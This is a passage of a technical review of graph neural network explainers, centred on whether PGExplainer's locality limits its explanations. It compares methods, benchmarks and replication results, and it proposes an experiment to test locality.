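*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which needs no training or embeddings. SubgraphX starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, keeping the largest connected piece, until the subgraph is small enough. It repeats this 20 times in a tree search that explores promising branches more often.

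SubgraphX scores each candidate by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It treats the candidate as one player and each remaining node as a separate player. It then samples groups of the other players and measures how much the GNN's prediction changes when the candidate joins each group. Nodes outside the group stay in the graph with all their features set to zero. With 100 samples, scoring a candidate takes 200 runs of the GNN.

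This does not completely escape locality, even though every run includes the readout. To save time, Yuan and colleagues let only nodes within L hops of the candidate take part, where L is the number of GNN layers. All other nodes have zero features in every run. The score of a nitro group is therefore the same whether or not the molecule has a second one far away.

Suppose motif A is the candidate and motif B is a single atom more than L hops away. If the GNN follows the rule "A or B", the full Shapley value of A is 0.5, because A changes the prediction only if it joins before B. It is also 0.5 under "A and B", where A has to join after B. With the restriction, B is always absent, so SubgraphX would give A a score of 1 under "A or B" but 0 under "A and B", even though the prediction requires A in the second case.

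Yuan and colleagues tested the restriction on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. Fidelity here is the drop in predicted probability when the explanation is removed.

| Method | Seconds per graph | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| without the restriction | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

The restriction did not reduce fidelity, but this is a weak test of locality, because three hops from a candidate can cover much of a molecule this small. The restriction also explains little of the elevenfold difference in time, since the unrestricted version used ten times as many samples. Still, SubgraphX's explanations had a much stronger effect on the prediction than PGExplainer's. SubgraphX is also no slower for a handful of graphs, because training PGExplainer took about as long as five SubgraphX searches.

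### Generating a mask from a compressed graph

PAGE, the autoencoder method of Qiu and colleagues, calculates an edge's weight by applying a sigmoid to the inner product of its endpoints' vectors. The encoder has only two message-passing layers, so the weight depends on an even smaller neighbourhood than PGExplainer's scores do for a three-layer GNN. During training, another network predicts the GNN's output from the compressed features, but PAGE doesn't use this network to explain a new graph.

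PAGE can't mark an edge as irrelevant if the two atoms it joins have the same vector. The inner product is then a sum of squares, which cannot be negative, so the weight of the edge is at least 0.5. PGExplainer does not have this restriction.

Qiu and colleagues report PAGE's clearest improvement on BA-Shapes, where distant motifs do not matter. Keeping only PAGE's top five edges preserved 91.1% of the GNN's predictions, compared with 53.4% for PGExplainer. On Mutagenicity (called MUTAG above), keeping half of the edges preserved 63.5% of predictions with PAGE, slightly less than the 65.0% with GNNExplainer. PAGE's main advantage there is speed. Training took 78 seconds and explanation took 0.09 seconds, compared with 340 and 0.35 seconds for PGExplainer. GNNExplainer took 534 seconds in total.

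### Removing groups of edges together

Some recent methods directly target joint effects, where several edges matter together but not separately. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents SeeExplainer, which divides the graph into groups of nearby nodes. It removes each group and each edge between groups in turn, and measures how much the GNN's output changes. The explanation consists of the groups and edges whose removal has a larger effect than removing an average edge.

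Since every test runs the GNN on the rest of the graph, distant motifs can affect the result. Under "A and B", removing either motif changes the prediction, so SeeExplainer can find both. Under "A or B", removing one doesn't change the prediction while the other remains, so SeeExplainer may find neither, whereas PGExplainer tends to keep both.

SeeExplainer groups nodes using only the graph's structure, with nodes that have many neighbours as centres. It splits a group in two if the parts' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the whole group's ratio. This rule would keep a nitro group's three atoms together, but it splits a ring of six atoms, because the ring has a ratio of 1 and two chains of three atoms have ratios of 2/3 each. SeeExplainer would therefore not test the joint effect of a benzene ring's atoms.

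In experiments on ten datasets, SeeExplainer had by far the highest fidelity, for example 78.6 on Mutagenicity compared with 7.8 for PGExplainer. Fidelity is high when keeping only the explanation preserves the model's output and removing it changes the output. But the experimenters set the size of the other methods' explanations, while SeeExplainer determined the size of its own. An explanation that contained almost the whole graph would also score well.

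The stated running time, proportional to (m + n) log n for m edges and n nodes, covers the grouping but not the tests. SeeExplainer must run the GNN at least once per edge to find the average effect. That is about 31 runs for an average molecule in Mutagenicity and 716 for an average graph in DD, a protein dataset.

### Measuring how motifs combine

Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method, can score a subgraph without removing it. It divides a GNN's output among the walks that carry information through its layers, and a subgraph's score is the sum of the shares of all walks that stay inside it. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate this sum in a single backward pass, without listing the walks. For a seven-layer GNN and a subgraph of five nodes, this reduced the time from 142 seconds to 0.01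 seconds.

The result includes joint effects within a connected group, such as a nitro group and the carbon ring next to it. It cannot include joint effects between separate groups, because no walk inside the subgraph crosses from one to the other, so their combined score is always the sum of their individual scores. Xiong and colleagues also define a version that includes walks outside the subgraph but gives them less weight. A walk still has only as many steps as the GNN has layers.

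Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, measure joint effects explicitly. If ν(S) is the GNN's output when only the nodes in S keep their own features, the joint effect of two motifs is

$$m(A,B) = \nu(A,B) - \nu(A) - \nu(B) + \nu(\varnothing).$$

This can distinguish rules for which local edge masks look the same. For a GNN that outputs exactly 1 or 0, the effects are:

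| Rule for output 1 | Effect of A alone | Effect of B alone | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A but not B | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A positive joint effect means the motifs depend on each other, while a negative one means they are redundant or one cancels the other.

Calculating the effects of every set of nodes in a molecule with 30 atoms would normally take 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, runs of the GNN. Muschalik and colleagues' algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, needed 7,693 runs for one such molecule. When the readout and classifier are linear, a set of nodes can have a joint effect only if some single embedding depends on all of them, so the algorithm can skip sets for which no such embedding exists.

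The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood. A neighbourhood of 22 nodes has more than four million subsets, and the computation is infeasible for BA-Shapes, which has an average of 304 nodes within three hops. The default masking also replaces a node's features with their average over the graph. All nodes in BA-2motifs have the same features, so this masking changes nothing and all the effects would be zero.

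The saving also disappears for the GNNs in which distant motifs interact most freely. Muschalik and colleagues find that joint effects can extend beyond the neighbourhoods if the readout is a deeper network. Luo and colleagues use a maximum, which is also nonlinear.

With a linear readout, by contrast, an explainer may not need a view of the whole graph to reveal how distant motifs combine, because their contributions to the classifier's score before it is converted to a probability add up. Suppose motifs A and B each add 8 to this score, and a positive total means label 1. If the score without either motif is −4, one motif is enough and the GNN follows the rule "A or B". If it is −12, both are needed and the rule is "A and B". A user could work out the rule from an explainer that reported this starting score and the size and sign of each contribution, but PGExplainer's ranking of edges doesn't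 include this information.

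## Do the benchmarks reveal the effects of locality?

A benchmark can reveal a failure caused by locality only if the correct score for an edge depends on something too far away to affect the score PGExplainer gives it. The six standard datasets rarely meet this condition, because their motifs are small and their scoring rules don't test how distant motifs combine.

### Motif size and GNN depth

Luo et al. and Huang et al. both explain three-layer GNNs, so any motif with a diameter of at most 3 fits inside the computation graph of each of its nodes.

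| Motif | Edges | Diameter | Motif edges outside a node's computation graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| NH<sub>2</sub> or NO<sub>2</sub> group | 2 | 2 | none |
| five-node house | 6 | 2 | none |
| five-node cycle | 5 | 2 | none |
| six-node cycle | 6 | 3 | none |
| 3-by-3 grid | 12 | 4 | two, for a corner node |

Only the grid is too large to fit in the computation graph of every one of its nodes. Its opposite corners are four hops apart, so an explanation of one corner's label cannot include the two edges that meet at the opposite corner. The five nodes that are not corners have all 12 edges in their computation graphs. If the embeddings come from the full graph, each edge's score can still take the whole grid into account, because no edge joins two corners and every edge therefore has at least one endpoint within three hops of the entire motif.

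Published evaluations generally ignore edges outside the computation graph. Luo and colleagues extract the target's computation graph before they score any edges, and Huang and colleagues define each node-classification instance as the subgraph around the target. *GNNX-Bench* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), which compares 11 explainers, uses the word "graph" for this subgraph in node tasks. Nerini and colleagues count only the subgraph's edges in their measures.

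This is reasonable, since the missing edges cannot affect the prediction. Counting them would keep even a perfect explainer from reaching an AUC of 1. Suppose an explainer ranks a corner node's ten reachable grid edges above all others, and the two unreachable ones get a weight of zero, below every other edge in the subgraph. The AUC for that node would be 0.83. With equally correct rankings for the other nodes, the average over the grid's nine nodes would be 0.93.

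Locality could matter in graph classification, but neither standard dataset tests whether it does. Each BA-2motifs graph contains exactly one motif, so an edge's score never needs to depend on a second motif. Molecules in MUTAG can have several NH<sub>2</sub> and NO<sub>2</sub> groups, but the evaluation treats all of them as correct. An explainer that scores each group separately and highlights them all therefore gets a perfect AUC.

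The MUTAG evaluation even penalises the explanation that is optimal under Huang and colleagues' Theorem 2. If a molecule has two nitro groups and an explainer gives a weight of 1 to the bonds of one group and 0 to everything else, its AUC is only 0.75. An explainer that highlights both groups gets a higher AUC, although the theorem counts this as a failure of local explainers.

Luo and colleagues also exclude non-mutagenic molecules from the scoring. If a GNN required two motifs together to predict mutagenicity, a local explainer could wrongly highlight only one, but the molecules where this happened would be labelled non-mutagenic, so the evaluation would never count the error. BA-4motifs comes closer to testing the effects of locality because its coverage score is higher when the explainer chooses one motif, but a single local network can also achieve full coverage.

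### PGExplainer's accuracy in different papers

The published AUC figures differ so much that something other than locality must have a large effect on them. This table compares the original results with those in Huang and colleagues' paper:

| Dataset | PGExplainer, 2020 | PGExplainer, 2023 | GNNExplainer, 2020 | GNNExplainer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.925 | 0.742 |
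| BA-Community | 0.945 | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.708 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.987 | 0.760 | 0.948 | 0.540 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.907 | 0.679 | 0.875 | 0.714 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.926 | 0.566 | 0.742 | 0.499 |
| MUTAG | 0.873 | 0.843 | 0.727 | 0.606 |

PGExplainer's score falls most on BA-2motifs. The standard deviations there, 0.021 in the original paper and 0.004 in the later one, are far too small for ordinary variation between runs to explain the drop. Locality is not a plausible cause either, because it limited PGExplainer equally in both papers. GNNExplainer's score also fell on this dataset, to chance level, even though its weights are not local in graph classification.

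The AUC of 0.133 that Shan and colleagues reported for BA-2motifs is more informative than a score near 0.5. Reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.867, so the edge scores separated the motif from the rest of the graph fairly well. The embeddings must have contained the information needed to distinguish the two, but training led the explainer to generally score motif edges lower than other edges.

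On MUTAG the averages are similar, but the standard deviation in the later paper is 0.162. One failed run could produce a deviation this large. Nine runs with an AUC of about 0.90 and a tenth with 0.36 would give roughly the published mean and standard deviation. Reporting the individual runs would show whether PGExplainer usually works well and occasionally fails, or is unreliable in general.

There are several possible reasons for the differences between papers:

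- **The GNN.** Two GNNs can reach the same accuracy while relying on different edges. The width of the GNN matters too: in Huang and colleagues' test, widening it raised the AUC of a single scoring network on Tree-Cycles by 0.11.
- **The explainer's training.** The original paper leaves the number of sampled graphs and the exact size penalty unclear, so anyone who re-implements the method has to fill such gaps.
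- **The software.** Public versions of PGExplainer differ in how they compute embeddings, and in one of them the prediction has no influence on training.
- **The evaluation.** Papers may choose different nodes or graphs to explain, and may treat tied scores differently.

Neither paper changes these one at a time, so it is impossible to say how much each contributes.

### The replication study

The NeurIPS meta-reviewer had asked Luo and colleagues to ensure that others could reproduce their work. Holdijk and colleagues tried to do so in a 2021 replication study for the journal *ReScience C*. PGExplainer still outperformed GNNExplainer in their experiments, which supports the original paper's main empirical claim. But the paper alone did not give them enough information to reproduce the results, and their GNN architectures differ from those in the original code.

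They also found that batch normalisation ran in training mode during evaluation, which removes the limit on what an edge score can depend on. The original figures, whether high or low, are therefore a poor basis for conclusions about locality.

Holdijk and colleagues questioned the evaluation, particularly whether agreement with a planted motif is a valid test of an explanation. Luo and colleagues did not share these concerns.

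### Does the GNN use the planted motif?

The best-known version of this objection comes from a 2021 paper by Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer. In one of their examples, a GNN never uses one of the motifs. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), this happens because of the bias terms, constants that a network adds regardless of its input. With two labels, a GNN can learn to detect only motif B, and the bias terms then produce label A whenever B is missing.

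BA-2motifs allows this shortcut. A GNN could detect only the five-node cycle and predict "house" whenever the cycle is absent. It would classify every graph correctly, but the edges of the house would matter no more to its prediction than any others. A faithful explainer would then rank edges at chance level in the house graphs, which make up half of the dataset.

A GNN may also use only part of a motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) compares subgraphs by the entropy of the GNN's output, and reports that for several types of node, the square or triangle inside the house is a better reference explanation than the whole house. It has fewer edges but still gives the correct prediction in nearly all cases, with similarly low entropy. If the GNN relied on the triangle alone, an explainer that gave the triangle's three edges a weight of 1 and all others 0 would have an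 AUC of 0.75.

Conversely, an explainer can score well without having learned anything about the GNN. Faber and colleagues warned that a trivial rule, such as choosing the target's nearest neighbours, can recover some motifs. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* repeats this criticism of existing datasets and introduces ShapeGGen, a generator meant to avoid such problems. The state-of-the-art explainers tested with it failed on graphs with large reference explanations. These failures aren't clear evidence of an effect of locality, because larger explanations are harder to find for other reasons too, and some of the tested methods don't use node embeddings.

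*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) gives some evidence that the GNNs in its experiments did use the planted motifs, at least roughly. It scores explanations by their agreement with the motif and by whether the chosen edges are necessary and sufficient for the GNN's prediction. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a version of MUTAG, explainers that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other. This does not show that every trained GNN uses the motifs, and *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, also warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the reference explanation.

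### What happens when an evaluator removes an edge?

The alternative to using a planted motif is to remove the top-ranked edges, or keep only those, and measure how the GNN's output changes. This requires no assumption about what the GNN has learned, but it raises two other problems.

The first is that the GNN was never trained on such graphs. Breaking a benzene ring leaves a fragment that may not occur in any real molecule, and the prediction may change because the fragment is unlike the training data rather than because the ring was evidence for the label. *GInX-Eval* (2023) addresses this by retraining the GNN on the altered graphs. It tests PGExplainer among other methods and includes three reference points: random edges, the planted explanation and the planted explanation with its weights inverted.

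Retraining the GNN on the altered graphs brings them into the training distribution, but the result no longer describes the original GNN, because the retrained one can learn to use different evidence. For example, if every mutagenic molecule had two nitro groups, the retrained GNN could still classify the molecules perfectly after the evaluator removed one group from each.

The second problem is that "removing an edge" can mean two operations. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) call them structural deletion, which takes the edge out of the graph, and message suppression, which keeps the edge but sets its message to zero. If a layer averages its messages, deleting an edge gives the remaining messages more weight, while suppressing its message leaves their weights unchanged.

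Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two operations always give the same output if the layers add up messages without weights that depend on other edges. They then used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the edge weights rise from 0 to 1, to rank the edges in each graph once for each operation. They tested both rankings under both operations, in 11 combinations of a dataset and a GNN that normalises by degree or uses attention. In nine of the 11, each ranking had the larger effect on the output under the operation used to build it.

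So a comparison between explainers can favour whichever matches the evaluator. For GNNExplainer, the two operations gave the same ranking clearly different scores in seven of the 11 combinations. Di Mauro and colleagues did not test PGExplainer, but it also masks edges while it learns, so its results probably depend on the choice of operation too.

Another of their results shows how fragile such scores can be on BA-2motifs, where each undirected edge consists of two directed ones. For a GNN with degree normalisation, they found no clear advantage for matching operations when they removed directed edges separately, but a clear one when they removed both directions together.

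### Large benchmarks on real graphs

Kosan and colleagues compared seven explainers that search for a subgraph sufficient to preserve the prediction and four that search for changes that reverse it. No method was best at preserving predictions on all datasets. Kosan and colleagues recommend GNNExplainer or RCExplainer. RCExplainer is a trained method that searches for a set of edges whose removal reliably changes the prediction.

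For PGExplainer, the most useful numbers concern stability. Kosan and colleagues took the ten top-ranked edges from two explanations of the same graph and divided the number of edges in both by the number in either. The result is 1 for identical explanations and 0 for explanations with no edge in common. The table gives averages over three pairs of random starts, and over comparisons of a standard GNN with three other architectures:

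| Dataset | PGExplainer, different starts | PGExplainer, different GNNs | GNNExplainer, different starts | RCExplainer, different starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Proteins | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Mutag | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| IMDB-B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| AIDS | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| NCI1 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Mutagenicity is the dataset called MUTAG in most papers on PGExplainer, while Mutag is a separate set of 188 molecules. For comparison, two random sets of ten edges from an average Mutagenicity molecule would score about 0.19.

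PGExplainer was more stable than GNNExplainer on five of the six datasets, but two training runs on the same GNN could still produce quite different explanations. On Mutag, changing the random start altered PGExplainer's explanations more than changing the GNN's architecture did. An evaluation on Mutag based on one run of PGExplainer is therefore unreliable, and small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

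PGExplainer was also among the most stable methods when Kosan and colleagues added random edges to the graphs. They attribute this to its assumption that edges appear independently, but GNNExplainer makes the same assumption and was less stable. PGExplainer's use of one shared scoring network is a better explanation. Locality may also help, because a new edge cannot change any score outside its reach. Such stability is therefore not evidence that an explainer considers the whole graph.

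On Mutag, adding the next edge in PGExplainer's ranking sometimes made its explanations preserve fewer predictions. Kosan and colleagues point out that an edge's effect depends on which other edges are already in the explanation, and that an explainer can only approximate this. PGExplainer's fixed scores leave out this dependence even between neighbouring edges, so the result is not evidence of an effect of locality in particular.

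Finally, they removed the explanations and retrained the GNNs on what was left. Accuracy was often similar to that of the original GNNs, so they conclude that explainers capture only some of the signals in the data. But if molecules contain several pieces of evidence for the same label, one would expect similar accuracy even after removing a perfect explanation of the original GNN.

### Two evaluations from 2026

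Nerini and colleagues generated about two million explanations across ten tasks, but PGExplainer did not meet their selection criteria. For example, they required every method to explain node features as well as edges, and PGExplainer explains only edges. The most similar method in their study is GraphMask. They measure faithfulness as the share of steps at which removing edges in the explainer's order lowers the output more than removing them in random order.

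In node classification, GraphMask scored 0.43 on this measure and GNNExplainer 0.54, compared with 0.87 for Integrated Gradients. Random rankings should score 0.5, but ties count as failures, so 0.43 is not necessarily worse than random. GraphMask was also the slowest method, at 3.4 seconds per explanation, which suggests that the study optimised it separately for each prediction instead of using a shared, trained network. If so, its poor result is weak evidence about parametric explainers, because sharing the network made a large difference in GraphMask's original tests.

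The study cannot reveal the effects of locality because it only tests two-layer GNNs on node and edge predictions. It has no graph-classification task in which a readout could combine distant motifs.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) included PGExplainer and graph classification in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained 11,200 GNNs to test whether good explanations help a new GNN classify unfamiliar graphs, such as molecules that are heavier than those in its training set. During training, a penalty discourages the new GNN from relying on nodes outside the explanation. The score is the percentage by which this penalty improves accuracy on the unfamiliar graphs.

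With the planted or expert-annotated explanations and an attention-based GNN, the improvements in Zhang and colleagues' main table range from 0.01% to 10.58%. All are positive, but each is the highest of the results on the three remaining groups of graphs. If the penalty had no effect and the three results varied randomly and independently around zero, the highest would still be positive seven times out of eight.

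On a synthetic dataset with triangles as motifs, PGExplainer was one of the few explainers that improved accuracy, and it did so in three of the four groups. Many of the others scored exactly zero. In those cases, the pattern taken from the explanations was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so the penalty had no nodes left to act on. On molecules, most explainers helped, but much less than the expert annotations did.

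Zhang and colleagues process the explanations in a way that removes any effect of locality. They keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph, find the connected pattern that occurs most often across graphs, and mark every copy of this pattern as important. An explainer that correctly showed only one of two distant motifs would get the same final explanation as one that showed both.

### How to isolate locality

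The closest existing dataset to a suitable test is Synth-Dist, which Di Mauro and colleagues built. Each graph contains two identical houses, and its label depends on whether the distance between them is above or below a threshold. Graphs in both classes contain the same motifs, so a GNN cannot solve the task by counting motifs. The mean accuracy of the summing GNNs rose from 0.62 with two layers to 1.00 with five, which is good evidence that the task requires information to travel through the graph.

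But the edge scores gain the same reach as the GNN. Once the GNN has enough layers to relate the two houses through its messages, PGExplainer's inputs may also reflect both of them. A test of locality needs a task in which the readout combines information that no edge score can combine. It could work as follows:

1. **Place two motifs, A and B, at a controlled distance.** With L layers, B cannot affect the scores of A's edges if the motifs are more than L hops apart. If they are more than 2L hops apart, no single embedding can depend on both, so only the readout can combine them. For three layers, that means at least seven hops. The rest of the graph should be sparse, because the hubs of a Barabási–Albert graph would keep most distances shorter than this.
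2. **Use known joint rules.** The label could follow "A or B", "A and B" or "A but not B". Each graph should come in four versions, with both motifs, either one or neither. A neutral shape with the same numbers of nodes and edges should replace a missing motif, so that the graph's size does not reveal the label.
3. **Train GNNs with two to five layers and check that they follow the rule.** High accuracy is not enough. The GNN should classify all four versions of a graph correctly, at every distance in the test. Layers that add up messages would avoid the ambiguity about removing edges, and batch normalisation has to run in evaluation mode.
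4. **Compare the scores of A's edges with and without B.** Swapping A for the neutral shape shows how much A really matters to the GNN in each version, and it produces only graphs of a kind that the GNN has seen in training.

For a GNN that follows the rule exactly, the swap has these effects:

| Rule | Replacing A when B is present | Replacing A when B is absent |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | no change | label changes |
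| A and B | label changes | no change |
| A but not B | no change | label changes |

Beyond L hops, PGExplainer must give A's edges the same scores in both columns. "A and B" is the clearest case, because under "A or B" an explanation that shows both motifs can be good.

The equal scores follow from the mathematics, so the experiment should measure how much they harm the explanations. It could compare two versions of the scoring network, one that also receives the graph's readout vector and one that also receives the readout vector of an unrelated graph. Both would have the same number of weights, but only the first would have useful information about distant motifs. If locality is the problem, the first should do better once the motifs are more than L hops apart, and this advantage should begin at a greater distance in deeper GNNs. If both improve on ordinary PGExplainer by the same amount,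 the improvement comes from the larger network.

A further check would rule out lossy aggregation by training a small classifier to predict, from the embeddings of an edge's endpoints, whether the edge belongs to A. If the classifier cannot do this, PGExplainer could fail even with both motifs close together. The experiment also needs several GNNs and several runs of the explainer on each, because the variation in published scores might be larger than the effect of locality.
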